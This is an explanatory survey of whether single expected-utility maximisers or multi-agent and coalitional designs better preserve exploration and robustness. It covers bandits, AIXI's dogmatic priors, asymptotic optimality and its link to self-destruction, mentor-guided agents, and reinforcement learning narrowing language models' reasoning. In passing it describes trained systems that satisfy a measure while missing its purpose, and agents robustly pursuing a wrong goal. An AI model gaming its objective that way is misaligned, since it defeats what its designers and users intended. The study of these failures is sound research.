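# Whether one optimising agent or several interacting agents better preserve exploration and robustness

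## What is being compared, and what do exploration and robustness mean?

Researchers who design artificial agents disagree about whether a single agent with a single goal can be designed to keep trying new things and to keep working when something goes wrong. Some hold that these abilities require several agents, or several agent-like parts, with separate goals or views. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a household robot, a language model with access to a web browser, or a person.

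### The expected utility maximiser

The single agent in this dispute is usually an *expected utility maximiser*. It has one fixed utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number (higher for better), and it has probabilities for the outcomes that each action might bring. For each action a it computes

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

and it takes the action with the largest total.

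The best choice depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a long walk with a 0.6 chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella keeps the walker dry but burdened, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4 for dry and burdened, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

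Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes none of its decisions. This becomes a problem when there are two agents, because nothing makes Alice's 10 equal to Bob's 10. Anyone who wants to add their utilities must first decide how much a unit of Alice's utility counts relative to a unit of Bob's.

An agent with a "single goal" can have a utility function that covers health, knowledge, money and the welfare of strangers, as long as the function assigns one number to each outcome. An "action" can mean the next move or a plan for the next thousand moves. Unlike an agent that looks only at the next payoff, an agent that compares whole plans can take into account what it will learn along the way.

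The probabilities start from a *prior*, which is what an agent assigns to its hypotheses before seeing any evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the standard rule for revising them is to set the probability of every possibility that the evidence contradicts to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. For example, an agent that gives three possibilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then learns that the first is false, revises them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

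A hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes, because updating only rescales the probabilities. The prior also determines what the agent learns from experience. For example, after an agent has seen a hundred black ravens, some consistent priors lead it to expect the next raven to be black, and others do not.

### Exploration and exploitation

A gambler faces two slot machines with unknown payout rates. *Exploitation* means playing the machine that looks better given what the gambler knows so far. *Exploration* means playing a machine for what the gambler may learn from it, even if it looks worse. Exploring costs money now, but a gambler who doesn't explore may never discover the better machine.

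*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2018), an introduction to one method of exploration, describes a gambler who has played machine A 1,000 times and won 600 times, and has played machine B three times and won once. If the gambler's prior treats every payout rate as equally likely, two counts per machine are enough to track the evidence. Both counts start at 1. Each win adds one to the first count, and each loss adds one to the second. The estimated payout rate is the first count divided by the sum of the two, which is 601/1,002, or about 0.6, for A and 2/5, or 0.4, for B.

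A *greedy* player always takes the action with the highest current estimate. Here that player chooses A, wins about as often as expected, and so keeps choosing A, very probably for ever. But B has been played only three times, and on these counts there is still about an 18% chance that it pays out more than 60% of the time. One extra play of B would not change the greedy player's choice, because B would have to win three times in a row before its estimate (5/8) passed A's. Useful exploration often means choosing an action that looks worse for a while.

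The crudest remedy is an *ε-greedy* player, which usually takes the greedy action but, with a small probability ε, picks any action at random. Russo and colleagues object that this wastes trials. If a third machine had won 400 of 1,000 plays, the random picks would land on it as often as on B, even though those plays had almost ruled it out as the best choice.

Exploration has a slightly broader meaning for a group of agents. A group can also explore by having its members try different things at the same time, so the range of things they try counts as well as how long they keep exploring.

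### Robust to what?

In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich defines a robust system as one that remains safe and successful despite problems such as errors in how the problem was formulated or in the system's models, sensor failures, changes in the world, operators' mistakes and cyberattack. An arrangement that helps with one of these may not help with another. To compare one agent with several, it is enough to distinguish wrong beliefs or a wrong goal, a changed environment, and the failure of a part.

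Evidence can correct some wrong beliefs, such as a gambler's low opinion of a good machine, but errors are worse when the truth lies outside every hypothesis the agent has. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) calls the uncertainties that a computer can reason about explicitly "known unknowns" and the aspects of the world that its models leave out "unknown unknowns". A prior handles known unknowns, but it doesn't help a gambler whose hypotheses all assume a fixed payout rate when the machine pays only after midnight.

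A wrong goal is a different problem, because the agent may never observe any evidence against it. Suppose the owner of a gambling program wants money, but the program's utility function counts wins. The program will prefer a machine with many tiny payouts to one with a few large ones, and it will score well on its own utility function. Testing robustness to a wrong goal therefore requires a standard from outside the agent, usually what its designers intended.

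An agent with accurate estimates can still choose badly after its environment changes. Suppose the casino cuts machine A's payout rate from 0.6 to 0.2 after those first 1,000 plays. A greedy gambler who keeps adding to the old counts will need roughly another 1,000 plays before A's estimate falls to B's 0.4. The earlier plays that made the estimate reliable now slow its correction. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change *distribution shift*.

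Robustness can also mean that a system keeps working well enough when one of its parts fails, for example when a sensor sticks, a connection drops, or one program in a team starts returning nonsense. Spare parts help only to the extent that they do not fail for the same reason at the same time.

These properties can conflict. A system that keeps working when its parts break will also keep pursuing a goal that its designers got wrong.

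### Three arrangements that share a name

Writers use "multi-agent", "subagent" and "coalition" for arrangements that have little in common. The arrangements differ in whether the agents share a single goal, decision-maker or body.

A single agent can let rival hypotheses or rival goals share its decisions. Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* proposes giving each hypothesis about the world a vote on the next action in proportion to its probability. The vote goes to whichever action would be best if the hypothesis were true. An ordinary maximiser also considers all its hypotheses, but it averages over them, so an unlikely hypothesis with enormous stakes can outweigh many likelier ones. Voting caps a hypothesis's influence at its probability. The votes differ only over the facts, so there is still one goal, one decision-maker and one body.

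Goals can differ as well. Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) concerns two players with different beliefs and utility functions who build one machine to act for both. The players' utilities have no common scale, so the standard for the machine is *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other way of running it would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The machine is a single decision-maker with one body, but it starts from two goals. If the parties are parts of the agent, keep their separate goals and settle its behaviour by bargaining, they are *subagents* and the whole is a *coalitional agent*.

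*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a simulated creature to keep four internal quantities, comparable to water or blood sugar, near their target levels. The *monolithic learner* receives one reward, computed from all four shortfalls together, and learns one set of action values, which estimate the reward that will follow each action. The *modular learner* contains four networks, or modules, one per quantity. Every network receives the same observations, but its reward depends only on its own quantity, and it learns its own action values. The learner adds up the four values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum, apart from occasional random moves.

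With two modules, for example, the food module might assign a value of 3 to moving left and 1 to moving right, while the water module assigns 0 to left and 2.5 to right. The totals are 3 for left and 3.5 for right, so the creature moves right. Adding the values makes sense only if the modules use comparable scales. Dulberg and colleagues made the scales comparable by giving all four quantities the same target and the same reward formula.

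They note that agents "only have one body with which to act", so conflicts between needs must be resolved at some point. The monolithic learner resolves them in its reward, before learning starts. The modular learner resolves them only when it chooses an action. Both designs have one body and make one final choice, but the modular learner has several goals driving its learning.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one with a single locus of reasoning, meaning that one running copy of a language model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one loop, even if it uses tools or criticises its own work. A *multi-agent system* has several such loops, each with its own memory. The agents may send messages to one another, report to a coordinator, do both, or work in isolation until a last step combines their answers.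 Such a system has several decision-makers and, where the agents act on the world, several bodies. The agents often still share a goal because somebody has set the whole team one task. Competing firms have no common goal and share only their environment.

Researchers define this last group differently. Kim and colleagues include agents that never communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing such systems, counts a system as multi-agent only if some call to a model takes as input what another line of reasoning has produced. By that test, a majority vote over ten independent answers is single-agent, even if the answers come from different models. The same program can therefore count as several agents in one paper and as one agent sampled several times in another.

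### What makes a comparison fair

A team of K language-model agents that talks for T rounds makes about K × T calls to a model, where one agent answering once makes a single call. If the team does better, the talking may be the cause, or the extra computing may be. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two by asking what the best non-communicating system could achieve on the team's budget. With p for the share of correct answers,

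p(team) − p(one quick pass) = [p(team) − p(best single agent on the team's budget)] + [p(best single agent on the team's budget) − p(one quick pass)].

In an invented example, the team gets 70% right, while a single agent gets 60% in one quick pass and 68% when it uses the team's whole computing budget for longer thinking or repeated tries. Extra computing accounts for 8 points of the team's 10-point lead over the quick pass, and using several agents accounts for the other 2. If the single agent had reached 73% with the same budget, using several agents would have lowered the score by 3 points.

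Working out the team's budget takes some care, because agents that read one another's messages pay for the reading. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for a debate in which each agent, from the second round on, reads what the others wrote in the round before. The debate uses as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent answers from one agent, where r is the answer's share of the combined length of prompt and answer. Five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls. If prompts and answers are equally long, though, r is one half and the debate costs as much as twenty independent answers. A single agent with only ten tries would be a weak opponent.

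Tokens are also only one measure of computing. *PACE* lists six resources: tokens used for thinking, total tokens, money, waiting time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six at once, so the experimenter has to declare which ones will match before seeing any outcomes. The match need not always be exact. If a team beats a single agent that used at least as much of the declared resources, the team's gain over that agent is real. If a single agent does at least as well as the team while using no more of those resources, using a team has not helped.

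Which resource a comparison holds equal can matter a good deal. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, match only thinking tokens. This leaves out prompts and final answers, so it understates the computation used to read messages. Kim and colleagues hold prompts, tools and the computing budget constant. For learners built from modules, size is the obvious thing to match. Dulberg and colleagues gave two learners the same inputs and about 1.09 million adjustable parameters each, with one large network in the first learner and four smaller ones in the second. For rival hypotheses inside one agent, a fair test would keep the prior, the observations and the computation the same and change only the rule that turns beliefs into actions.

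Information needs the same treatment, and Tran and Kiela give a short argument for why. Let C be everything a single agent can see, and let M be the messages that a team produces from C. Any method of guessing the answer from M is also available to an agent with C, since it can write the same messages and then apply the method. So the lowest possible error rate with C is never higher than with M. The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of what it sees. But language models lose track of details in long texts, and once a model is in effect working from a damaged copy of C, the inequality no longer determines whether the single agent or the team should do better.

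According to a companion result in *PACE*, if all the agents in a team see the same evidence, their messages add no information about the answer, although writing and reading them may still help as extra computation. How much this extra computation matters depends on how far real agents fall short of ideal ones. This question is relevant to the disagreement between the researchers Richard Ngo and Cole Wyeth over whether agents with limited computing power need to be made of several parts.

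When agents hold different evidence, communication can add information, even if each piece is uninformative on its own. Suppose three agents each see a different toss of a fair coin and must work out whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two tosses give no clue to the answer, but all three determine it. A team that pools its tosses will therefore beat a single agent that sees only one or two, but only because the team has more evidence. A fair comparison would give the single agent all three tosses. Sometimes no single agent can have all the evidence, for example when it is held by hospitals that may not share their records. A team may then be the only practical choice because access is restricted, but a single agent with all the records might have done as well.

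## Does a single utility maximiser explore enough?

An expected utility maximiser explores only when some plan that includes trying an unfamiliar action has a higher expected utility than every plan that doesn't. How often that happens depends mainly on how much the agent values later rewards and on its initial beliefs.

### A safe action and an untried one

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions once a day. The safe action always yields a utility of 0.5. The agent has never tried the other action, which yields either 0.9 every day or nothing every day, and it considers the two possibilities equally likely. If it maximises only today's expected utility, it compares 0.5 with 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 and takes the safe action. It learns nothing from doing so, so it makes the same choice every day after that.

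The answer changes once later rewards count. Let a reward tomorrow be worth γ times the same reward today, a reward the day after γ² times, and so on. The number γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*, and a payment of x every day for ever is worth x/(1 − γ). One trial shows what the untried action pays, after which the agent can keep whichever action is better. The two plans are worth

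safe action for ever: 0.5/(1 − γ)

one trial, then the better action: 0.5 × 0.9/(1 − γ) + 0.5 × γ × 0.5/(1 − γ) = (0.45 + 0.25γ)/(1 − γ).

The trial is the better plan whenever γ is above 0.2, so even an agent that values tomorrow's reward at a quarter of today's will explore.

The same sum can be split into a loss today and a gain later. The trial lowers today's expected reward by 0.05. From tomorrow on, it raises the expected reward from 0.5 a day to 0.7, because the agent will then earn either 0.9 or 0.5 a day with equal probability. At γ = 0.9, the extra 0.2 a day has a present value of 1.8. This gain is the *value of information*, and it comes entirely from the chance that the result will change what the agent does. If the safe action gave a reward of 0.95, no result could change the agent's choice, and the information would have no value.

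With many uncertain options, comparing every possible plan quickly becomes unmanageable. The statistician John Gittins found a shortcut for problems in which the options are independent, the agent plays one at a time and the others stay as they are. An option's *Gittins index* is the guaranteed daily reward that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that reward for ever and trying the option first, with the freedom to switch to the reward later. Always playing the option with the highest index is optimal. For the untried action, the index g satisfies g = 0.45 + 0.5γg, so g = 0.9/(2 − γ). The index is 0.45 for an agent that ignores the future, exactly 0.5 at γ = 0.2, and about 0.82 at γ = 0.9, and any excess over 0.45 reflects the value of what the agent may learn from the trial.

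All of this assumes that the agent can go back. Suppose the bad outcome is instead a *trap*, a state that pays nothing and that the agent can never leave. The trial is then worth 0.45/(1 − γ) and the safe action 0.5/(1 − γ). Both values contain the same discount term, so making the agent more patient never makes the trial worthwhile. The agent will try only if it puts the probability of the good outcome above 5/9. Refusing is the right decision if its estimate of the risk is justified, but an agent that overestimates the risk will never discover its mistake, because it never tries.

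### How an optimal learner settles on the worse option

One trial was enough above because the payoffs never varied. Suppose instead that the good version of the untried action pays 1 with probability 0.9 each day and otherwise pays nothing, while the bad version never pays. The averages are still 0.9 and 0. A first payoff of 1 proves that the action is good, but a first payoff of 0 only lowers the probability of the good version from 0.5 to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

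Is a second trial worthwhile? With p for the current probability of the good version, it costs an expected 0.5 − 0.9p today. With probability 0.9p it reveals a good action and so adds 0.4 a day from tomorrow. The agent should try again only if

0.36p × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.5 − 0.9p.

At γ = 0.9 this requires p to be above roughly 0.12, so after a single failure the agent returns to the safe action. From then on it receives only payments of 0.5, which give it no information about the other action, so its belief never changes again. If the other action is good, an optimal agent has a one-in-ten chance of abandoning it permanently after one failure. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives up only after two failures in a row, which reduces that chance to one in a hundred. No discount factor below 1 reduces it to zero, because a long enough run of failures always makes giving up optimal.

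Economists call this *incomplete learning* and first found it in the theory of prices. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how demand responds to price and must choose from a finite set of prices. Even under the optimal policy, the seller may never learn the true demand and may stay with the worse price for good. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found the same in a much wider class of problems, where under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced the effect to discounting in problems where the Gittins index gives the optimal policy.

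None of these agents has reasoned badly, because by its own prior, each expected to lose more from further trials than from the risk of abandoning a good action. A maximiser therefore always explores enough by its own standard, but it may explore too little for an observer who wants the best option found with certainty. This gap can be closed with little loss of expected utility. According to *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989), there is always a policy within any chosen small margin of the optimum that learns everything the data could reveal, although other policies within the same margin lead to quite different beliefs. In the example, the agent could retry the abandoned action on rare and ever more widely spaced days, since discounting makes the expected loss from those distant trials almost zero today.

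### When even a greedy learner succeeds

Many practical systems do not plan for learning. They are greedy, meaning they always take the action with the best current estimate. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when such a learner still finds the best action. Their learner has a finite list of possible reward functions, each giving an average reward for every action. At each step, it picks the function that best fits the payoffs so far and takes the action that function ranks highest.

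The greedy learner succeeds if the problem is *self-identifiable*, meaning that knowing the exact average reward of any inferior action is enough to show that it is inferior. The learner's *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action, then grows only logarithmically with time. If the problem is not self-identifiable, the list contains a *decoy*, a false reward function under which some inferior action would be the best one and would have the same average reward as it really has. The learner then has a positive probability of getting stuck on that action for ever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

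In the running example, if the untried action's average reward is really 0.9, the false possibility that it is 0 is a decoy. That possibility makes the safe action best, and the safe action's average reward is 0.5 either way. The learner therefore can't discover the error by taking the safe action, however many days it does so. It could if it knew that the two averages add up to 1.4, because an accurate estimate of the safe action's average would then give the other.

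Slivkins and colleagues conclude that the greedy learner fails on almost every problem with linear rewards, or with rewards that merely vary smoothly from one action to the next. It does better when each decision comes with background information, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and reward depends on that information in a simple linear way. If the cases are diverse enough, they call for different actions, so the learner collects evidence about every action without deliberate exploration. But any reasonable algorithm succeeds on self-identifiable problems, so the greedy learner's success on them is weak evidence in its favour. The failures may also be rare in practice, since the proof shows only that the probability of getting stuck is positive, and it could be very small.

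A small probability matters less in an experiment with a fixed end. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, studied greedy rules that start with some imaginary evidence. After N plays and S successes, an option scores

(S + α)/(N + β),

where α counts pretend successes and β pretend plays. With α = β = 3, an option whose only play failed scores 3/4 instead of 0, so it gets further chances. After nine straight failures it is down to 3/12. Larger values make the rule slower to drop an option.

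For a fixed number of plays T, Zhou and colleagues split the regret into two parts. The first comes from playing weak options before dropping them, and it rises with the amount of imaginary evidence. The second comes from settling on an inferior option, and it falls exponentially as the imaginary evidence increases. It equals T times the sum, over all inferior options, of the probability of settling on each one multiplied by its loss per play. When the amount of imaginary evidence balanced the two parts well, the greedy rules matched or beat leading exploration methods in simulation, including Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. Regret still grows linearly in the long run, but so slowly that the curve looks flat over 5,000 plays. Such a learner explores enough for its horizon if somebody has set the amount of imaginary evidence sensibly.

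### A prior that forbids exploration

In those problems the learner knows the general form of its environment. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard model of an agent that assumes almost nothing about its environment. It gives a positive prior probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, typically more to those with short programs, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the *value* of a policy, which is the discounted average of the rewards it will bring. No computer can run AIXI, but it shows what a maximiser with unlimited computing power would do.

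A program's length depends on the programming language, so there are many such priors. For prediction, the choice of language makes little difference, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice can determine how an agent behaves. Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*.

Start with any computable policy π, for instance "always take the safe action", and any ordinary AIXI prior. Averaging all environments with the weights of that prior gives a mixture, ξ. Now define one more environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π prescribes, ν produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ does. After the first deviation, ν pays 0 for ever. The dogmatic mixture is

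ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their proportions matter. The share of ν is 1/(1 + ε) and the share of ξ is ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1 these are 10/11 and 1/11. Every computable environment still has positive probability, so in the formal sense the new prior is as open-minded as the old one.

These shares never change while the agent follows π, because Bayes' rule shifts probability towards whichever hypothesis gave the evidence a higher probability, and ν and ξ give all evidence on this path the same probability. After a million safe days, the agent is still as sure that deviating leads to permanent ruin as it was on the first day.

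That leaves the choice between following π and deviating. Both components agree on what following π brings, so its value under ξ′ equals its value under ξ. Deviating is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, which gives

value of deviating ≤ (10/11) × 0 + (1/11) × 1 ≈ 0.091 < 0.1.

So whenever the agent expects more than 0.1 from following π, following π is the only optimal action. The safe action yields 0.5, far above that bound. The dogmatic prior in effect turns the running example into its trap version, where the trap has probability 10/11 and the agent has no way to test for it.

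Leike and Hutter give an example in which this is plainly absurd. An agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior built around π, AIXI follows π and earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than it would earn by tossing a coin. Only an agent that looks a single step ahead is immune, because it ignores the threat of future ruin. A more patient agent keeps following π to avoid that ruin, even though patience led to exploration in the simple example.

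AIXI keeps learning about the path it follows. Its forecast of its own future rewards converges to the truth, and it may stay wrong only about actions it doesn't take. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend this forecasting in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. They prove that the predictions converge to the true distribution if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe. This helps such agents predict one another, but an agent can accurately forecast what will happen and still be wrong about what an action it never takes would have led to.

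### Is the problem only a bad prior?

It is hard to dismiss dogmatic priors on the grounds that nobody would choose one. Leike and Hutter themselves call the underlying programming languages unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. One proposal is to accept a language only if a short program translates between it and some reference language. The language behind the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 can pass this test, because running the reference language on it takes at most 4 extra bits, and the translation in the other direction is also short if π is simple. The test also leaves open which reference language to choose.

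A better prior would not ensure that the agent explores enough. The usual standard is *asymptotic optimality*, which means that in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's value and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks towards zero over time. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that no agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments meets this standard, whichever prior it uses.

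Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example of an agent that stops exploring. A safe action pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the day never comes, one quarter that it has already come, and smaller probabilities for each later day. Its discount factor is 0.9. An immediate trial is worth it, because the plan of trying once has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying. But suppose the agent tries on day 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the day never comes is now 102/103, and another trial is worth at most

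(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

That is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the action again. If the action starts to give rewards on day 200, the agent will never find out.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out Orseau's general proof using an environment where the safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and every exploratory move leads into a long stretch without reward. If the agent kept exploring for ever, its forecasts of its own rewards would become accurate, so it would expect almost nothing each time it set out. But the probability it assigns to this environment never falls below its initial value w, so it can always expect at least w/2 from the safe action. At some point, therefore, it stops exploring. A second environment can be identical up to that point, but with later exploration leading to a reward of 1. The agent cannot tell the two apart,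 so in the second it keeps choosing the safe action and falls short by one half for ever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an idle machine, because Leike and Hutter proved that over all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that never does anything. Any rival that does better than a given policy in some environment must at some point choose a different action. There is a computable environment that leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses as the given policy does and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in all of them.

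### Adding exploration to a single agent

An agent can be asymptotically optimal if it explores more than expected reward justifies. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore developed in 2013, does this in phases. Whenever the agent expects to learn more than a threshold amount, it stops pursuing reward for a while and acts to gain as much information as possible. The threshold falls over time. If the prior contains only a finite amount of information to gain, the phases become rarer, and between them the agent's beliefs about all courses of action are approximately right. BayesExp is asymptotically optimal on average over time, whatever its prior, if the number of future steps it cares about grows more slowly than its age. A related agent, Inq, explores at random with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain. When discounting is geometric, as in the examples above, Inq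 meets the stricter standard, under which the shortfall itself goes to zero.

*Optimism* is simpler. The agent acts as if the most favourable hypothesis consistent with the evidence were true. In the running example, it would assume that the untried action gives a reward of 0.9, try it, and drop the assumption if it received no reward. Cohen and colleagues note that the guarantee for optimism holds only in a restricted set of environments.

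While BayesExp explores, it gives up expected reward, so it is no longer a pure expected utility maximiser. It is still one decision-maker and needs no bargaining between parts. A defender of coalitions could instead describe it as two drives, one for reward and one for information, that take turns, since both descriptions fit the same program.

Some maximisers explore enough without modification. Hutter proved in 2005 that the ordinary Bayesian maximiser is asymptotically optimal if it knows that its environment has finitely many fully visible states and that it can reach every state from every other, and if the number of future steps it cares about grows without limit. Such an environment has no traps, and the agent always looks far enough ahead for further exploration to be worthwhile. The result fails if the horizon is fixed, and a dogmatic prior can then keep the agent from exploring,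 as before.

Traps limit how well any agent can be guaranteed to perform. Leike gives an example with two environments. In the first, pressing the left button leads to a reward of 1 for ever and pressing the right button to 0 for ever. In the second, the buttons are swapped. Whichever button the agent presses first, in one of the environments it never gets any reward, and its regret grows in proportion to time. Learning guarantees therefore need a *recoverability* assumption, which says that the loss from behaving badly until now and then switching to the best policy shrinks towards zero as time passes. Given recoverability and a well-behaved discount function, an asymptotically optimal agent's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step goes to zero. The original running example avoids this problem because a bad trial wastes only one day, but the version with a trap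 violates the assumption.

### The opposite danger

Asymptotic optimality judges an agent only against what is still possible from its current situation. An agent in a trap meets this standard because every action there is equally useless. The standard therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid traps, and even some reason to enter them, since what looks like a trap might lead to something valuable.

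Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They assume that the agent is asymptotically optimal in the stricter sense in every computable environment, and that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value ever closer to the maximum of 1. The running example meets the second condition because it offers at most 0.9. They prove that for any event, with probability 1, it either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, after some time, no recognisable opportunity recurs from which the agent could bring it about in a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability.

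The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every sequence of actions infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tried some sequence only five times. Some computable environment behaves just like the true one until the sixth attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes a sixth attempt cannot distinguish the two environments, so in the one with the reward it falls permanently short of the best achievable value, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts.

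Suppose the event is the agent's own destruction, and some sequence of actions causes it with a probability of at least 1% per attempt. The agent's chance of surviving n attempts is then at most 0.99ⁿ, which is below 1% after 500 attempts and goes to zero as n grows. The agent can avoid this only if destruction becomes inaccessible. That would be harmless for a chess program. For an advanced agent in the real world, Cohen and colleagues compare it to a mental hospital taking away a patient's pens. They regard it as incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer do anything that might destroy it can do very little.

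The theorem sets no time limit, so destruction may be a very long way off. It also assumes that the agent must succeed in every computable environment, however far-fetched. As a child, one of the three authors was bothered that he could never settle whether jumping from a great enough height would enable him to fly, a question that an asymptotically optimal agent has to settle. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for agents that meet the looser standard of optimality on average over time. BayesExp and Inq try everything even if the environment does contain a heaven.

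This result makes AIXI's habit of giving up exploration look more sensible. Cohen and colleagues say that an agent which decides that further exploration is not worth the risk seems to be behaving reasonably. Giving up exploration can leave a maximiser stuck with a mediocre action, but it can also save it from destruction. The result doesn't favour coalitions over single agents either. It applies to anything that picks actions, observes payoffs and can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so subagents that share one body and together guarantee asymptotic optimality would also end up destroyed or incapacitated.

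Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor in the long run. Their agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, but when it explores, it defers to the mentor, who chooses the action. The more it expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to defer. Mentee achieves the goal, and its probability of deferring goes to zero, as long as the number of future steps it takes into account stays bounded and its hypotheses include the mentor's actual policy. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

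The mentor has to be safe but need not be an expert. Alternatively, the agent could explore by itself while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this design when the mentor can recognise danger in time. They doubt that a mentor can do so in complex environments, because it may have avoided some disastrous sequence of actions only because the sequence was too complicated and unfamiliar for anyone to think of.

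## What goes wrong in AI systems trained hard on one objective?

The agents in the last section worked out their actions from a prior, but most AI systems in use are neural networks, which get their behaviour from training. In *reinforcement learning*, a network tries something, a reward scores the result, and a training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training hard on a fixed target has produced systems that try too few methods, learn poorly, satisfy a measure while missing its purpose, or lose to absurd opponents. If the target causes these failures, a group that shares it will fail in the same way, so the failures would not be evidence for coalitions and teams.

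### Language models that stop trying other methods

Developers teach language models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, often eight or sixteen. A program checks the answers, and training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely.

The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

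pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@10. Suppose method A solves only 60% of the problems, method B solves only the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish between the two kinds of problem. Before training, it picks each method half the time, so its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. Training favours A because A earns a reward more often. When the model picks A 90% of the time, its pass@1 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, but its pass@10 has fallen to about 86%, because many sets of ten attempts never use B. A model that always picked A would score 60% however many attempts it had.

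Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but their *base models*, the versions before this training, overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. When Yue and colleagues read one base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved, they found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

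Training also reduces *policy entropy*, which measures how spread out a model's choices are. For options with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Four equally likely next words give an entropy of 1.39. If one word has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. The entropy is zero when one word is certain.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models without any measure to protect entropy. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Accuracy R followed the curve

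R = b − a × exp(H),

where a and b depend on the model and the data. Accuracy therefore rises as entropy is used up, and it cannot pass b − a, the value at zero entropy. A curve fitted to only the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

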